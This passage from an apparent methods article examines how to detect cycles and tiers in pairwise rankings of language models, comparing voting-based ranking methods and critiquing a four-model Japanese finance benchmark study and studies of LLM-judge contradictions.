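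Random results score higher when there are few models. The average coefficient for coin flips is 0.75 with three models, 0.5 with four, 0.3 with eight and 0.14 with twenty. A coefficient of 0.75 is therefore no better than chance for three models, but far from random for twenty. Even a perfect score, which means there are no cycles, is weak evidence with few models. Five models whose results are coin flips reach it 12% of the time, so a study that finds no cycles needs at least six models to reject coin flips at the usual 5% level. A standard approximate test exists for larger numbers of models, but R Documentation's *circular*, the manual page for a function that calculates the coefficient, warns that the test works only for more than four items and may be wrong for fewer than eight.

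The coefficient also ignores margins. Win rates of 51% count as much as win rates of 90%, both in cycles, which lower the coefficient, and in orders, which raise it.

### Tables that cannot contain a cycle

Some studies would find no cycle whatever the models were like. The commonest reason is that all the comparisons come from one average score. Here are invented scores for three models on three prompts:

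| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

If we count the prompts on which each model scored higher, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Comparing their average scores instead gives the order B, A, C. Ranking models by a single number each, such as an average or a Bradley-Terry score, cannot produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that whenever a table without ties has no cycle, some set of scores agrees with every majority. But those scores only need to put the models in the right order. Tiers are defined by the gaps between models, and the absence of a cycle places no limit on those gaps.

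Missing pairs can also make cycles impossible to observe. A benchmark that compares every model only with one reference model never compares all three pairs in any triple. If a study instead picks each pair at random with probability p, each triple is complete with probability p³. Comparing 20% of the pairs therefore completes less than 1% of the triples on average. Eight models form 56 triples, so the expected number of complete triples is below one half.

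A small panel of voters can have the same effect. A cycle of three models needs a majority for each of its three links, and a consistent voter can support at most two of them. Four voters can therefore give the links at most eight votes. A cycle needs nine, three for each link, so four consistent voters can never produce a cycle of three. Two voters cannot either, although three can. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* reports that with four voters and three alternatives, 31% of simulated majorities were not transitive. All of these cases must come from ties, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

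Voters who influence one another make cycles rarer without making the winning models any better. Raffaelli and Marsili simulate voters who gain from agreeing with the majority. When this pull is strong enough, the voters all settle on one ranking, which may be any of the possible ones, and a consistent majority becomes more likely as the number of alternatives grows, whereas with independent voters it becomes less likely. Several language model judges trained on one another's verdicts might behave in the same way, in which case their shared order would be weaker evidence than the same order from as many independent judges.

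### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

A judge can be perfectly consistent even if its answers have nothing to do with the models' ability. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that shuffles the candidates and then answers every comparison from that order. It never produces a cycle, so its coefficient of consistency is always 1, but a second run would give an unrelated ranking.

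They therefore separate two properties. Consistency within a run is the absence of cycles in one set of comparisons, which ζ measures. Stability between runs is the agreement between the rankings from two sets of comparisons. For this they use Kendall's τ, the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. All four combinations are possible:

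| | Stable between runs | Unstable between runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Few cycles within a run** | A judge that always prefers the longer answer | A random order, reported consistently |
| **Many cycles within a run** | The same circular verdicts every time, turned into the same ranking | Coin flips |

To test whether the two properties occur together in practice, Pokharel and colleagues had three small language models judge which of two people should get priority. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with seven or eight billion parameters. The cases were 1,584 households seeking housing in St. Louis, divided into three groups, and 500 patients in an emergency department. Each run covered about 40% of the possible pairs.

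Llama had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four datasets, but Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four, even though its coefficient was the lowest on three of them. The choice of judge would therefore depend on whether someone checked only for cycles or only for stability. The fraction of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of people grew, whereas it would fall under a Bradley-Terry model with equal gaps, so these judges were not simply confusing close neighbours on a long, evenly spaced scale.

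A ranking's stability depends on the amount of data as well as on the judge. In a simulation with 30 items and a coefficient of about 0.86, the agreement between two rankings was only about 0.55 when each used 20% of the pairs. It rose steadily to 1 when both used all the pairs, because they were then based on the same comparisons. The coefficient, estimated from the complete triples, stayed the same on average whatever share of the pairs was used. An unstable ranking with few cycles may therefore need more comparisons rather than a better judge.

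A judge can pass both checks and still be wrong. One that always prefers the longer answer cannot contradict itself on any prompt, and it will give the same verdicts if asked again. If some models usually write more than others, it will rank them by length, probably with no cycle and possibly with clear tiers. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect a perfectly consistent bias. Detecting one requires a different test, such as padding the weaker answers and checking whether the verdicts change.

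## What does agreement between ranking methods show?

If several methods produce the same order from the same comparisons, that order seems less likely to be an artifact of one method. Chang and colleagues, for example, got the same order from three methods on their finance benchmark. But methods can agree even when the comparisons contain a cycle, and can disagree when there is no cycle.

### Four methods on one win matrix

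In the example by Xing where Bradley-Terry scores put the Condorcet winner second, the win matrix is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 88% |
| C | 40% | 12% | – |

Borda's method gives a model one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. A model's total over all voters is therefore its number of pairwise wins, so if every pair is compared equally often, the Borda order is the order of average win rates.

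Copeland's method ignores the size of the wins and counts how many rivals each model beats by majority.

Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, starts from the clearest results:

1. List the pairs by margin, largest first. B beats C by 76 points, and A beats both B and C by 20 points.
2. Go down the list and accept each result, so that B ranks above C, and then A above B and C.
3. Skip any result that would complete a circle with results already accepted. In this example there are none.

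| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (score relative to C) | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Borda (average win rate) | 60% | 64% | 26% | B, A, C |
| Copeland (rivals beaten) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Ranked Pairs | – | – | – | A, B, C |

The methods disagree even though there is no cycle. B's place in the first two rows comes from its large win over C. The Bradley-Terry scores predict that B beats A 53% of the time, but B wins only 40%.

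Lanctot and colleagues explain that Copeland and Ranked Pairs always put a Condorcet winner first, while Borda may not. Copeland ranks models by how many rivals they beat, and only a Condorcet winner beats them all. Ranked Pairs skips only results that would complete a cycle, and a Condorcet winner cannot be part of one. Borda instead guarantees that if two halves of a benchmark produce the same winner, the whole benchmark does too. No method that always names a winner without using chance can guarantee both properties.

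Which order is right depends on why B beats C so clearly. Xing built the example from models whose true values are 2, 1 and 0, so A is the best, but voters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. In that case, the Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings are wrong. But if someone wants the model most likely to beat a randomly chosen rival in this field, B is the right choice. Xing also found more cyclic variation in Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would explain.

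Bradley-Terry and Borda always give the same ranking when every pair counts equally, because each model's fitted win probabilities then add up to its actual total. In that case, reporting both adds no evidence. The rankings can differ when some pairs have more comparisons than others. If B and C met only half as often as the other pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit would put A narrowly first. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, Chatbot Arena corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on rarely compared pairs, which would put B back in first place.

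Copeland and Ranked Pairs also agree whenever a field has no cycles or ties, because both return the majority order. So if they disagree, there must be a cycle or a tie. If either disagrees with Borda, as in Xing's example, it may mean only that the win rates do not fit a single scale.

### Agreement in spite of a cycle

Ranking methods can agree even when the models form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 51% of the time. The average win rates are 69.5% for A, 50% for B and 30.5% for C, so Borda and Bradley-Terry both give the order A, B, C. Ranked Pairs gives the same order because it accepts the two 90% results and skips C's win over A.

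Agreement between methods therefore doesn't show whether cycles exist, and finding them requires inspecting the win matrix. The Bradley-Terry scores don't reveal this cycle. They are evenly spaced and predict that A beats C about 75% of the time.

It would take about 10,000 comparisons for C's 51% to be two standard errors above half, so most studies could not establish that this cycle is real. Showing that the models don't lie on a single scale takes far less data. If they did, two steps of 90% would give A a win rate of about 99% against C, and a nearly even result over a few dozen comparisons rules that out, whichever side of 50% it falls on.

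Copeland is the exception here, since each model beats one rival and all three get the same score. The Copeland scores are the numbers sᵢ in Kendall and Babington Smith's formula, so if there are no tied pairs, readers can calculate the number of cyclic triples from them without seeing the matrix. They can't do this if a study breaks ties in the scores and publishes only the order.

Trying more methods of the same kind would not help. Aazami and Bray (2025) describe a family of such methods in *p-Orderings*. Each method scores every possible order by raising the margin of each majority that the order contradicts to a power p and adding the results, then chooses the order with the smallest sum. With p = 1 this is the Kemeny-Young method, which finds the order that disagrees least with the votes. If the margins are all different and none is zero, a large enough p gives Ranked Pairs. In the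 example, the order A, B, C contradicts only one majority, which has a margin of 2 points. Every other order contradicts at least one majority with a margin of 80 points, so every method in the family chooses A, B, C.

The methods are more likely to differ when the margins in a cycle are closer together. In a four-candidate election from Aazami and Bray, the results are:

| Result | Margin | Ranked Pairs |
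|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 11 | accept |
| C beats D | 9 | accept |
| D beats A | 7 | skip |
| B beats C | 5 | accept |
| B beats D | 3 | accept |
| A beats B | 1 | accept |

Ranked Pairs gives the order A, B, C, D, with A first even though it lost to last-place D. Borda puts B first, because B's margins add up to +7 and A's to +5. Under Copeland, A and B tie with two wins each.

### A rating that respects the Condorcet winner

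Leaderboards usually publish ratings, and it is possible to calculate ratings that favour a Condorcet winner. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*. Each competitor a gets a rating θₐ, and each vote for a over b adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)).

The penalty is near 0 if a's rating is far above b's and near 1 if it is far below. The constant τ sets how large the gap must be. With widely spaced ratings, the total penalty is close to the number of votes that the ranking contradicts, so minimising it approximates Kemeny-Young. Under Bradley-Terry, the penalty for contradicting a vote has no upper limit, which is one reason lopsided results have so much influence on the fit.

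The method guarantees that, when the total penalty is as small as possible, a Condorcet winner has the highest rating allowed. To see why, suppose that the winner beats some rival by 60 votes to 40. The penalties for two opposite votes always add up to 1, so 40 votes on each side cancel out, whatever the ratings are. That leaves 20 votes for the winner, and raising its rating always reduces their penalty. The same is true against every other rival. (If the permitted range of ratings is narrow, another model may share the highest rating.)

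Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization can rank different candidates first. In an example with five voters, three rank the candidates C, A, B and two rank them A, B, C. A majority ranks C first, and so does Soft Condorcet Optimization. Elo puts A first because A wins 7 of its 10 pairwise comparisons and C wins only 6.

The guarantee depends on finding the smallest possible penalty, and the usual search method can get stuck before reaching it. The paper tested the search on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an archive of data from elections, sports and other sources. Among the sets that had a Condorcet winner, the search ranked it first in 92% to 100% of those with up to 500 alternatives, depending on the number of alternatives, and in 56% of those with more than 500. Copeland would have ranked it first every time, since it only counts majorities.

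The case for the new method is stronger when most pairs have never met. The paper ranked 52,958 human players of Diplomacy, a board game for seven, from 28,049 games and used the ranking to predict the results of 3,000 other games. Of the 21 pairs of players in each game, the new method put 8.10 in the wrong order on average, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. The improvement is small, and 8.10 is the method's lowest error on the test games at any point in the calculation. The error rose again after that point. Neither test used language models.

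Soft Condorcet Optimization still returns a single order when there is no Condorcet winner. For the cycle with win rates of 90%, 90% and 51%, that order is again A, B, C.

### Choosing a mix of models

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*). A model drawn at random with these probabilities wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any rival. Such a lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 100%.

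In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins in the example are 80, 80 and 2 points, so A and C get about 49% each and B gets 1%. C, which the other methods rank last, has the same probability as A, which they rank first, because C is the only model that beats A. If A had won 51% of its comparisons with C instead of 49%, it would have been the Condorcet winner, with a probability of 100%. Sampling noise can therefore easily change the result when the top models are close.

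Khalaf and colleagues describe the models with a positive probability as a natural "top tier", but this tier does not group models by similar ability. In the example, it includes both A and B, although A beats B 90% of the time. A Condorcet winner is the only model in the top tier, even if it beats each rival by just 51% to 49%.

Maximal lotteries, like top cycles, can also sort a whole field into levels by repeated removal. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) did this for 25 language models from that year, removing the models with a positive probability at each step. They used the eight tasks of AgentBench, a benchmark for models that act in environments such as databases and websites. The first six of the 17 resulting levels contained one model each, with GPT-4 at the top, and the seventh contained two. Unlike a single order, these levels can show where cycles may be. But two models can also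 share a level because they tied, which can easily happen with eight tasks as voters if each model wins four.

One objection to maximal lotteries is that they can favour models that serve some users poorly. Khalaf and colleagues show this with votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They grouped 37,109 votes on 23 models by the language of the prompt, which was English for 71% of the votes and Polish, Russian or Chinese for the rest. The lottery based on all the votes chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average but noticeably worse in some languages. The objection applies to any method that puts a Condorcet winner first, since the majorities that make a model the winner may come mostly from one large group.

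The alternative, a robust lottery, allows for other mixes of languages. It maximises its lowest average win rate against any rival, across all mixes within a chosen distance of the actual one. At a distance of zero, it is the ordinary maximal lottery. At the largest distance, it covers every mix, including one with only Polish prompts. On the LMArena votes, the robust lottery divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

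To test the lotteries, Khalaf and colleagues set aside 20% of the votes. As the distance grew, the win rate rose in the worst-served languages and fell modestly in the best-served ones. The ordinary lottery's overall win rate was about 6 points lower on the new votes than on the original ones, while the most robust lottery's was only about 2 points lower.

The evidence that preferences differ by language is weaker than the total number of votes suggests. The largest difference was between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. English votes favoured Opus and votes in the other three languages favoured Flash, but the pair received only 54 English, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so even Polish, which has the second-most votes, averages only about 19 per pair. Some of the apparent disagreement is probably noise. With enough votes, a separate Polish leaderboard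 would serve Polish speakers better than a random draw from four models.

### Who finds a good model near the top?

People often try the first few models on a leaderboard and keep the one they like. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore ask whether every large group of users can find a model it likes near the top of a ranking. They call the top k models locally stable if, for each lower-ranked model, at most 1/k of users (one third when k is 3) prefer it to all of the top k.

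A win matrix doesn't contain enough information to answer this question. In an example with models a to f, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in the reverse order. Each model then beats every later one by 60% to 40%. The top three are a, b and c, but 40% of users prefer f to all of them, which breaks the limit. Haghtalab and colleagues give a second set of rankings that produces the same win matrix, but every user's favourite is a, b or c. Both sets have the same Condorcet winner and no cycle, and any method that uses only the matrix gives the same ranking for both sets.

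To tell such cases apart, a leaderboard needs several comparisons from each user. Haghtalab and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses which models to show each user. It repeatedly searches for users whom the models chosen so far serve badly and adds models for them. The proven guarantee is weak. For a single list of k models, the share of users who prefer some outside model to the whole list is at most about 16/k, which is no limit at all when k is 16 or less. For a full ranking, the 16 becomes about 64.

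The algorithm did much better in a test based on LMArena data. It has to choose its own comparisons and so could not run on votes already collected, so Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users. They calculated a Bradley-Terry ranking of 20 models for each of the 20 largest categories of prompts, and gave each simulated user a random variation on one of these rankings. With small variation from the category rankings, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking broke the limit for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it broke the limit only for the top five, and with large variation it never did. The new algorithm and a simpler version stayed within the limit throughout. In one run, the median user made 24 comparisons for the main version and 5 for the simpler one.

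The category rankings suggest why Bradley-Terry failed. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only sixth overall, but it came first in two categories that together supplied 30% of the users. That share exceeds the limits of 25% for the top four and 20% for the top five. The later release of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, so many of the users who count as badly served under the test could have found a newer version of their favourite at the top.

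## Did the four-model finance benchmark show tiers of ability?

Chang and colleagues found a Condorcet winner and no cycles on their Japanese finance benchmark. They took this as a sign of tiers of ability rather than a voting paradox, with one dominant model above three close ones. But their win matrix looks more like a ladder than two tiers, and 253 questions are too few to establish most of the differences between the models.

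### Forty-five settings as voters

The benchmark, JF-ICR, tests whether a language model can tell how firmly a Japanese company commits itself when answering an investor. Peng, Xiang and colleagues built it from questions and answers at investor briefings and shareholder meetings (*EBISU*, 2026). Two finance experts labelled each answer on a five-point scale from strong refusal (−2) to strong commitment (+2). The task is hard because Japanese companies often decline indirectly. "We will consider it" is a weak commitment if taken literally, but in business Japanese it is often a polite refusal.

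Chang and colleagues gave 253 items to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, with their reasoning features turned off. They used five rubrics, or sets of instructions for choosing a label. One asked for the literal meaning, one for the pragmatic meaning in Japanese business culture, and one for a balance of the two. A strict rubric set a high bar for strong commitment, and a minimal one gave only a line per label. Each model answered under each rubric at three temperatures, which control how random its output is. That made 15 runs per model, and three metrics scored each run:

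- Exact accuracy is the share of items that get the right label.
- Macro-F1 averages a score for each of the five labels. A label's score is high only if the model finds most of the items that have it and rarely applies it to others.
- Weighted kappa measures agreement with the experts beyond what chance would produce, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

The voters are the 45 combinations of rubric, temperature and metric. Each setting prefers whichever model scores higher.

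### A ladder in the win matrix

Chang and colleagues report that Claude won 67–82% of the settings against its three rivals, GPT won 64–69% against Gemini and Qwen, and Gemini won 60% against Qwen. Their Bradley-Terry strengths are 0.84 for Claude, 0.18 for GPT, −0.38 for Gemini and −0.63 for Qwen.

These figures are enough to work out the whole matrix. Because a Bradley-Terry fit preserves each model's total wins, the strengths imply totals of 101, 75, 52 and 42. If there were no ties, only one set of results matches both these totals and the published ranges:

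| Pair (winner first) | Settings won | Win rate | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, GPT | 30 of 45 | 67% | 66% |
| Claude, Gemini | 34 of 45 | 76% | 77% |
| Claude, Qwen | 37 of 45 | 82% | 81% |
| GPT, Gemini | 31 of 45 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT, Qwen | 29 of 45 | 64% | 69% |
| Gemini, Qwen | 27 of 45 | 60% | 56% |

One score per model is enough to reproduce all six win rates to within about five percentage points. The largest errors arise because GPT did slightly better against Gemini than against Qwen, even though Gemini beat Qwen. This is soft intransitivity, but with 45 comparisons per pair, noise could easily produce it. The win rates give no reason to doubt that the four models lie on a single scale.

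On that scale, Claude is 0.66 above GPT, GPT is 0.56 above Gemini, and Gemini is 0.25 above Qwen. GPT is closer to Claude than to Qwen, so the spacing doesn't suggest one model above a tier of three. At most, Gemini and Qwen form a bottom tier, with GPT and Claude at separate levels above them.

The close cluster of three comes from the scores themselves. These are the results under the balanced rubric at temperature zero, with a last row for a program that gives every item the commonest label, weak commitment:

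| | Correct of 253 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 156 | 0.617 | 0.511 | 0.428 |
| GPT | 142 | 0.561 | 0.389 | 0.358 |
| Gemini | 140 | 0.553 | 0.372 | 0.339 |
| Qwen | 137 | 0.542 | 0.361 | 0.340 |
| Always weak commitment | 139 | 0.549 | 0.142 | 0 |

Here Claude is 14 questions ahead of GPT, and only five questions separate GPT from Qwen. All three metrics show the same pattern.

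The win matrix and the scores differ partly because the matrix counts a win by two questions the same as a win by fourteen. A model that leads by two questions in most settings will therefore get a clearly higher Bradley-Terry strength, although users would not notice the difference. The scores have a different weakness because they come from a single rubric and temperature, while the matrix covers all 15 runs.

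The accuracy figures may also make the lower three models look more alike than they are. All three score within three questions of the program that ignores the text, and Qwen scores below it. They do much better than that program on the other two metrics, so their predictions carry some information about the correct answers. More than half of the items have the same label, so models with different skills can easily get about the same number right.

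### Differences of a few questions

To test whether the accuracy differences could be due to the choice of questions, Chang and colleagues redrew the 253 items at random 2,000 times and recalculated the differences each time. The p-values for Claude's lead were 0.012 over Qwen, 0.040 over Gemini, and 0.080 over GPT. For the three pairs without Claude, the p-values were between 0.55 and 0.76.

Testing six pairs makes it more likely that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by requiring the smallest of the six to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. None of the differences passes, including Claude's lead over the weakest model. The models may still differ in ability, since with 253 questions an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about six points, and a real lead of five points would often go undetected.

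A larger set of tests, using a different method, compared the accuracy of every pair in each of the 15 runs. Of these 90 tests, 41 had a p-value below 0.05, and five survived the Holm correction. Two of the five were between Claude and Qwen under the literal rubric, and three were between GPT and Qwen under the pragmatic rubric. A more lenient correction, which aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported, left 17:

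| Pair | Runs with a significant difference (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Claude, GPT | 0 |
| Claude, Gemini | 0 |
| Claude, Qwen | 4 |
| GPT, Gemini | 1 |
| GPT, Qwen | 6 |
| Gemini, Qwen | 6 |

Of the 17 significant differences, 16 involve Qwen, and 13 are between members of the supposed cluster of three. If Claude stood well above that cluster, most of the differences should involve Claude. On this evidence, it is at least as reasonable to describe the field as three close models and a weaker one, Qwen.

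Claude's lead in macro-F1 is larger, at 0.12 over GPT, but it could depend on a single item. Only two of the 253 items are strong refusals, and macro-F1 gives that label as much weight as weak commitment, which has 139 items. Identifying one of the two strong refusals, without using the label wrongly elsewhere, raises a model's macro-F1 by 0.13 compared with identifying neither.

The number of separate questions in the benchmark is also somewhat uncertain. Peng and colleagues and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for JF-ICR* both describe 94 items, but the file that Chang and colleagues downloaded had 253 rows. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that if some rows are variants of others, the uncertainty would have to be recalculated. In the worst case, with only 94 independent items, the standard errors would be about 1.6 times as large, and Claude's lead over Qwen would not be significant even without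 a correction.

### Five rubrics cast most of the votes

The 45 settings are not independent. They all use the same questions, and each run supplies three votes from one set of answers, so a model that happens to get a few extra items right in one run will tend to gain on all three metrics. A win in 30 of the 45 is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from independent settings, which would be fairly good evidence.

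Chang and colleagues changed one thing at a time and measured the share of model pairs whose order in the ranking reversed, which averages 50% for unrelated rankings. Changing the temperature reversed 12% of pairs on average, and changing the metric 19%. Changing the rubric reversed 47%, so rankings from two different rubrics were little more alike than two random orders. These estimates have no margins of error, but they suggest that the 45 settings behave more like five voters with nine votes each. With only five independent voters, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 22 points, and even Claude's 82% against Qwen would be less than two standard errors above half.

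The rubrics matter this much because they change many labels. When the instructions changed from literal to pragmatic, Claude relabeled 30% of the items, Gemini 28%, GPT 19% and Qwen 17%. Claude moved 58 items from weak commitment to neutral, about four times its 14-question lead over GPT. The labels changed about as much between the balanced and minimal rubrics, so the length of the instructions may matter as much as the interpretation they ask for.

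This also affects how much the absence of a cycle means. With the other results unchanged, a cycle among GPT, Gemini and Qwen would have required Qwen to beat GPT. Qwen won 16 settings against GPT, seven short of the 23 it needed. Each rubric accounts for nine settings, so replacing one that favoured GPT with one that favoured Qwen could have produced a cycle without any change in the models.

Chang and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which compares the observed results with results shuffled at random. For each of the six pairs of models, they calculated the share of settings that contradicted the overall Bradley-Terry ranking, then added up the shares. The total was 2.10. In the shuffled data, the total averaged 2.71, with a 95% range of 2.31 to 3.15. They cautiously interpret this as evidence that the models differ in ability, but not that the ranking is the same under every setting.

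A real cycle among the other three models could also pass this test, because Claude's wins account for much of the result with or without one. Suppose Claude's results stay the same, but GPT, Gemini and Qwen form a cycle in which each beats the next in 70% of the settings. Any order of the three then contradicts at least one 70% majority, yet the best order gives a total of about 2.06, which is further from the shuffled average than the observed 2.10.

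The calculation is also unclear. The published win rates add up to a total of about 1.8, not 2.10. The described procedure could not change the total, because it shuffles each pair's wins among the settings without changing the number of wins. The actual test must therefore have differed from the description.

### Two dropped metrics

Chang and colleagues began with five metrics but dropped two from the main ranking under a rule they had set in advance. To be kept, a metric had to leave a model enough room to improve on the program that always gives the most common label, depend on at least 50 items, and show differences between models larger than its standard error.

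Within-one accuracy failed because it was too easy to score well on. It counts a label as correct if it is at most one step from the experts' label, so "weak commitment" is also correct for items labelled neutral or strong commitment. Chang and colleagues estimate that always giving this label would score about 91%. Their label counts imply a score of 95% (240 of 253), which strengthens the case for dropping the metric.

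Worst-class accuracy, a model's accuracy on the label it handles worst, failed the rule because it was too noisy. Only two items are strong refusals, so one answer can change the accuracy on that label by 50 points. Macro-F1 passed because Chang and colleagues counted all 253 items as its support, although a fifth of the score depends on the same two items.

With all five metrics, which gave 75 settings, the ranking methods no longer agreed. Bradley-Terry put Qwen third and Gemini fourth, while Borda and Ranked Pairs kept Gemini third. The disagreement arose without a cycle, and Chang and colleagues attribute it to noise from the two weak metrics, which affects the methods differently.

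Noise alone cannot make the Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings differ, however. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) also proves that the two rankings must agree when every pair has equally many comparisons, and here each pair was compared in all 75 settings. The two methods must therefore have counted some results differently, most likely ties, which one method may have ignored and the other broken. Worst-class accuracy would produce many ties, since any model that misses both strong refusals scores zero.

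For the same reason, the three methods' agreement on the 45 settings is limited evidence. Without ties or cycles, agreement shows only that the majority order matched the order of average win rates.

To find out which metrics caused the disagreement, Chang and colleagues removed them one at a time. Claude came first and GPT second in every case, so the table gives only the model in third place:

| Metrics used | Bradley-Terry | Borda | Ranked Pairs |
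|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Qwen | Gemini | Gemini |
| Without within-one accuracy | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini |
| Without worst-class accuracy | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |
| Without exact accuracy | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |
| Without macro-F1 | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |
| Without weighted kappa | Qwen | Gemini | Gemini |
| Without either weak metric | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini |

Removing either weak metric restores agreement, as Chang and colleagues emphasise, and so does removing exact accuracy or macro-F1, which both passed the rule. Only removing weighted kappa leaves the methods divided, so this test doesn't single out the weak metrics as the cause. In three of the four cases where agreement was restored, the methods placed Qwen third, ahead of Gemini, which is the opposite of their published order. The simplest explanation is that the two models are nearly tied, so almost any change can reverse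 them.

Each weak metric also produced disagreement when used alone. With only worst-class accuracy, all three methods put Gemini first, and Claude came second, third or fourth depending on the method. Claude is thus the Condorcet winner for the chosen metrics, but not for every way of scoring the same answers. This exception matters little because worst-class accuracy depends so heavily on two questions.

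### Two explanations that the data cannot separate

Chang and colleagues offer two readings of their results. The first, measurement failure, is that ranking methods disagree because some metrics contain too little information, and that the disagreement disappears when those metrics are removed. The second, a boundary condition, is that one dominant model and three weaker, closely matched models don't produce cycles under any metrics, and that Gemini and Qwen swap places because they are nearly tied. Chang and colleagues say that four models and 253 items from one dataset cannot show which reading is right.

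Another problem with the boundary-condition reading is that models close in ability are more likely to form a cycle, so their closeness cannot explain why there was none. A clear ranking from strongest to weakest would better explain the absence of a cycle, but then the lower three models would not be a tier.

It is also hard to identify a tier from four models, because a gap between two of them may only mean that the study left out the models in between. Peng and colleagues tested 22 earlier models on the 94-item version. The top six got 57, 56, 53, 52, 49 and 48 items right, with no obvious break. Llama 4 Scout was first with 61%, almost the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the later study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fifth with 52%. These scores are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different prompts and numbers of items. Qwen3-235B, for example, got 46% in the earlier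 study and 54% in the later one. Still, the scores give little reason to think that a wider field would have a gap below Claude.

Chang and colleagues propose repeating the study on another benchmark with ordered labels, with the analysis plan fixed in advance. They also suggest using models that differ more in ability, from a field where Bradley-Terry and Condorcet methods have already disagreed. But larger differences in ability alone would make a cycle less likely. A more demanding test would use many models with similar average scores but different strengths, and enough questions to tell their results apart.

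A companion study, *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), came closer to finding one model above three equals. Nearly the same four models, with GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.4, made simulated cryptocurrency trades and explained their decisions. Three language model judges scored 250 explanations from each model on a five-point scale. Claude came first with every judge, so its lead didn't depend on its own model's verdicts. The average scores of the other three were within 0.03 points of each other, and the study groups them as a "tie-class" without ranking them. Even Claude's lead may partly reflect the length of its explanations, because the judges gave correct but very short explanations an average of 1.54 points, compared with 4.35 for ordinary ones. 84% of Gemini's explanations had fewer than 60 tokens, while none of Claude's did.

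Majority votes among the three judges in that study would also have produced a Condorcet winner and no cycle. The lowest rank correlation between two judges was 0.2. Since both put Claude first, they must have ranked the other three models in exactly opposite orders to get that correlation. Their votes on those models cancel out, so the third judge's order decides each majority. The votes would therefore give a complete and consistent ranking of three models that the study found to be tied.

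## Do language model judges produce cycles?

Language model judges can produce cycles when they compare answers two at a time. Studies since 2025 have found such cycles on some prompts, though rarely when judges see each pair of answers in both orders. In the cryptocurrency study, each judge scored one explanation at a time, and one set of average scores cannot form a cycle.

### Contradictions on a single prompt

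The closest study of the question, by Xu and colleagues, found cycles on single prompts but none in the averaged win matrix. Newer models have since replaced the ones it used. GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. Each judge had to name the better of two answers, and the probability it gave to each name measured its preference. The judge compared each pair four times, twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the four probabilities.

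An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. Three results were a contradiction if they fitted no ranking, even one with ties, as when A beats B and B beats C but A and C tie. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a tie or a loss have 27 possible outcomes. Of these, 14 are contradictions, but only two are cycles. (The paper's printed list of the 14 includes two consistent orders and omits two contradictions, apparently by misprint.)

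The paper also gives results without the tie band, so that practically every comparison has a winner and every contradiction is a cycle:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo: contradictions | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo: contradictions | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One above two close ones (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
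| Two close ones above a third (Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradiction rate of 21–23% is only coincidentally close to the 25% that coin flips would give. The 25% counts only cycles, and this judge's cycle rate never exceeded 2%. If wins, ties and losses were equally likely, 52% of triples would be contradictory.

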